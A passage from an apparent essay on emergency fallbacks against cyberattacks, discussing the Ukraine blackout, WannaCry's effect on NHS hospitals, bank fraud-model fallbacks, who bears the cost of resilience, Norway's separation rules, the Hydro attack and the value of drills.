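The attackers who caused the blackout in Ukraine targeted a fallback. In at least one company, they found the backup power supply on the network and reprogrammed it so that the company's own buildings or computers would lose power during the blackout. They also flooded a call centre with thousands of calls, which stopped customers from reporting outages. A bank that plans to confirm payments by phone when its fraud model fails should expect attackers to flood its phone lines too.

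A fallback for emergencies can also be less secure than the system it replaces. Staff allowed to approve payments without the model are an obvious target for criminals posing as their manager.

The risk of attack is a good argument against fallbacks that share a network or passwords with the main system, but a weaker one against fallbacks that work by refusing requests. An attacker who forces a bank to cap transfers at £500 inconveniences customers but does not bypass a check. Offline backups and hand-operated breakers are also difficult to attack from another country. Criminals may still trigger a cap to cause disruption or extort money from the bank, so the bank needs a way to lift it gradually.

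### Who pays and who benefits

A firm that pays for a fallback often protects other people too. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that infected English hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients a day after the 2017 attack. Total activity across the health service did not change significantly, so other hospitals may have taken some of their patients. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* found that an attack on one hospital group coincided with disruption at neighbouring hospitals.

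For the 20 banks, the fallback saves 16 a year and costs 5. But suppose customers bear 85% of the losses, as with fraudulent credit transfers in Europe. The banks' own saving would then be only 2.4 a year, so they would have no financial reason to pay 5, even though society would gain 11. If the banks had to repay all the victims, they would keep the full saving. A regulator could also require the fallback, or the government could pay for part of it.

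Steffenson adds that the benefit of a fallback is nearly impossible to quantify until a firm needs it, whereas the savings from connecting everything are immediate. Operators of power, water and health services have strong short-term reasons to stay connected, and failures of these services would hurt the most people.

### Drills and legal duties

Norway's emergency preparedness rules require hydropower facilities to keep their control systems separate from the owner's IT platform, and there is some evidence that this helps. In the 2019 attack on Hydro, the company's power plants ran as normal, while its smelters needed more manual work and some of its other plants stopped. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a power plant doesn't need a list of customers' orders to run. The separation rule also doesn't require staff who can run the plant by hand.

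CISA's CI Fortify programme advises American operators to practise replacing systems and switching to manual processes. The guidance isn't binding, but the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects regulators, insurers and courts to find it hard to ignore after an incident. For water companies, WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* recommends testing isolation plans periodically and keeping a printed copy, since a plan stored on the network may be unavailable during an attack.

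Elections in which voters mark paper ballots have a built-in fallback, because officials can count the ballots by hand if the software fails or someone disputes the result. Voters mark new ballots at every election, so the fallback can't become outdated, though the people who count still need practice.

Evidence that drills work is mostly anecdotal. Hydro had rehearsed a cyber attack and credits its emergency organisation with an orderly response, but it had not imagined an attack as large as the one it suffered. Its drills also could not supply workers who knew how to run the machines. Cloudflare has rehearsed its emergency access routes but hasn't yet needed them in a comparable outage.

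Fallback drills should include a few realistic intrusions that the analysts don't know about in advance. The airline pilots in the 2014 simulator study had more trouble with mental tasks than with flying by hand, and a drill in which analysts work through a printed checklist would miss that kind of weakness.

Hospitals could provide better evidence because so many have suffered cyberattacks. Researchers could find out which hospitals had rehearsed working on paper for more than three days, then compare death rates during the attacks. Well-prepared hospitals may be better run in other ways, so researchers would have to compare each hospital's death rate during the attack with its rate beforehand.
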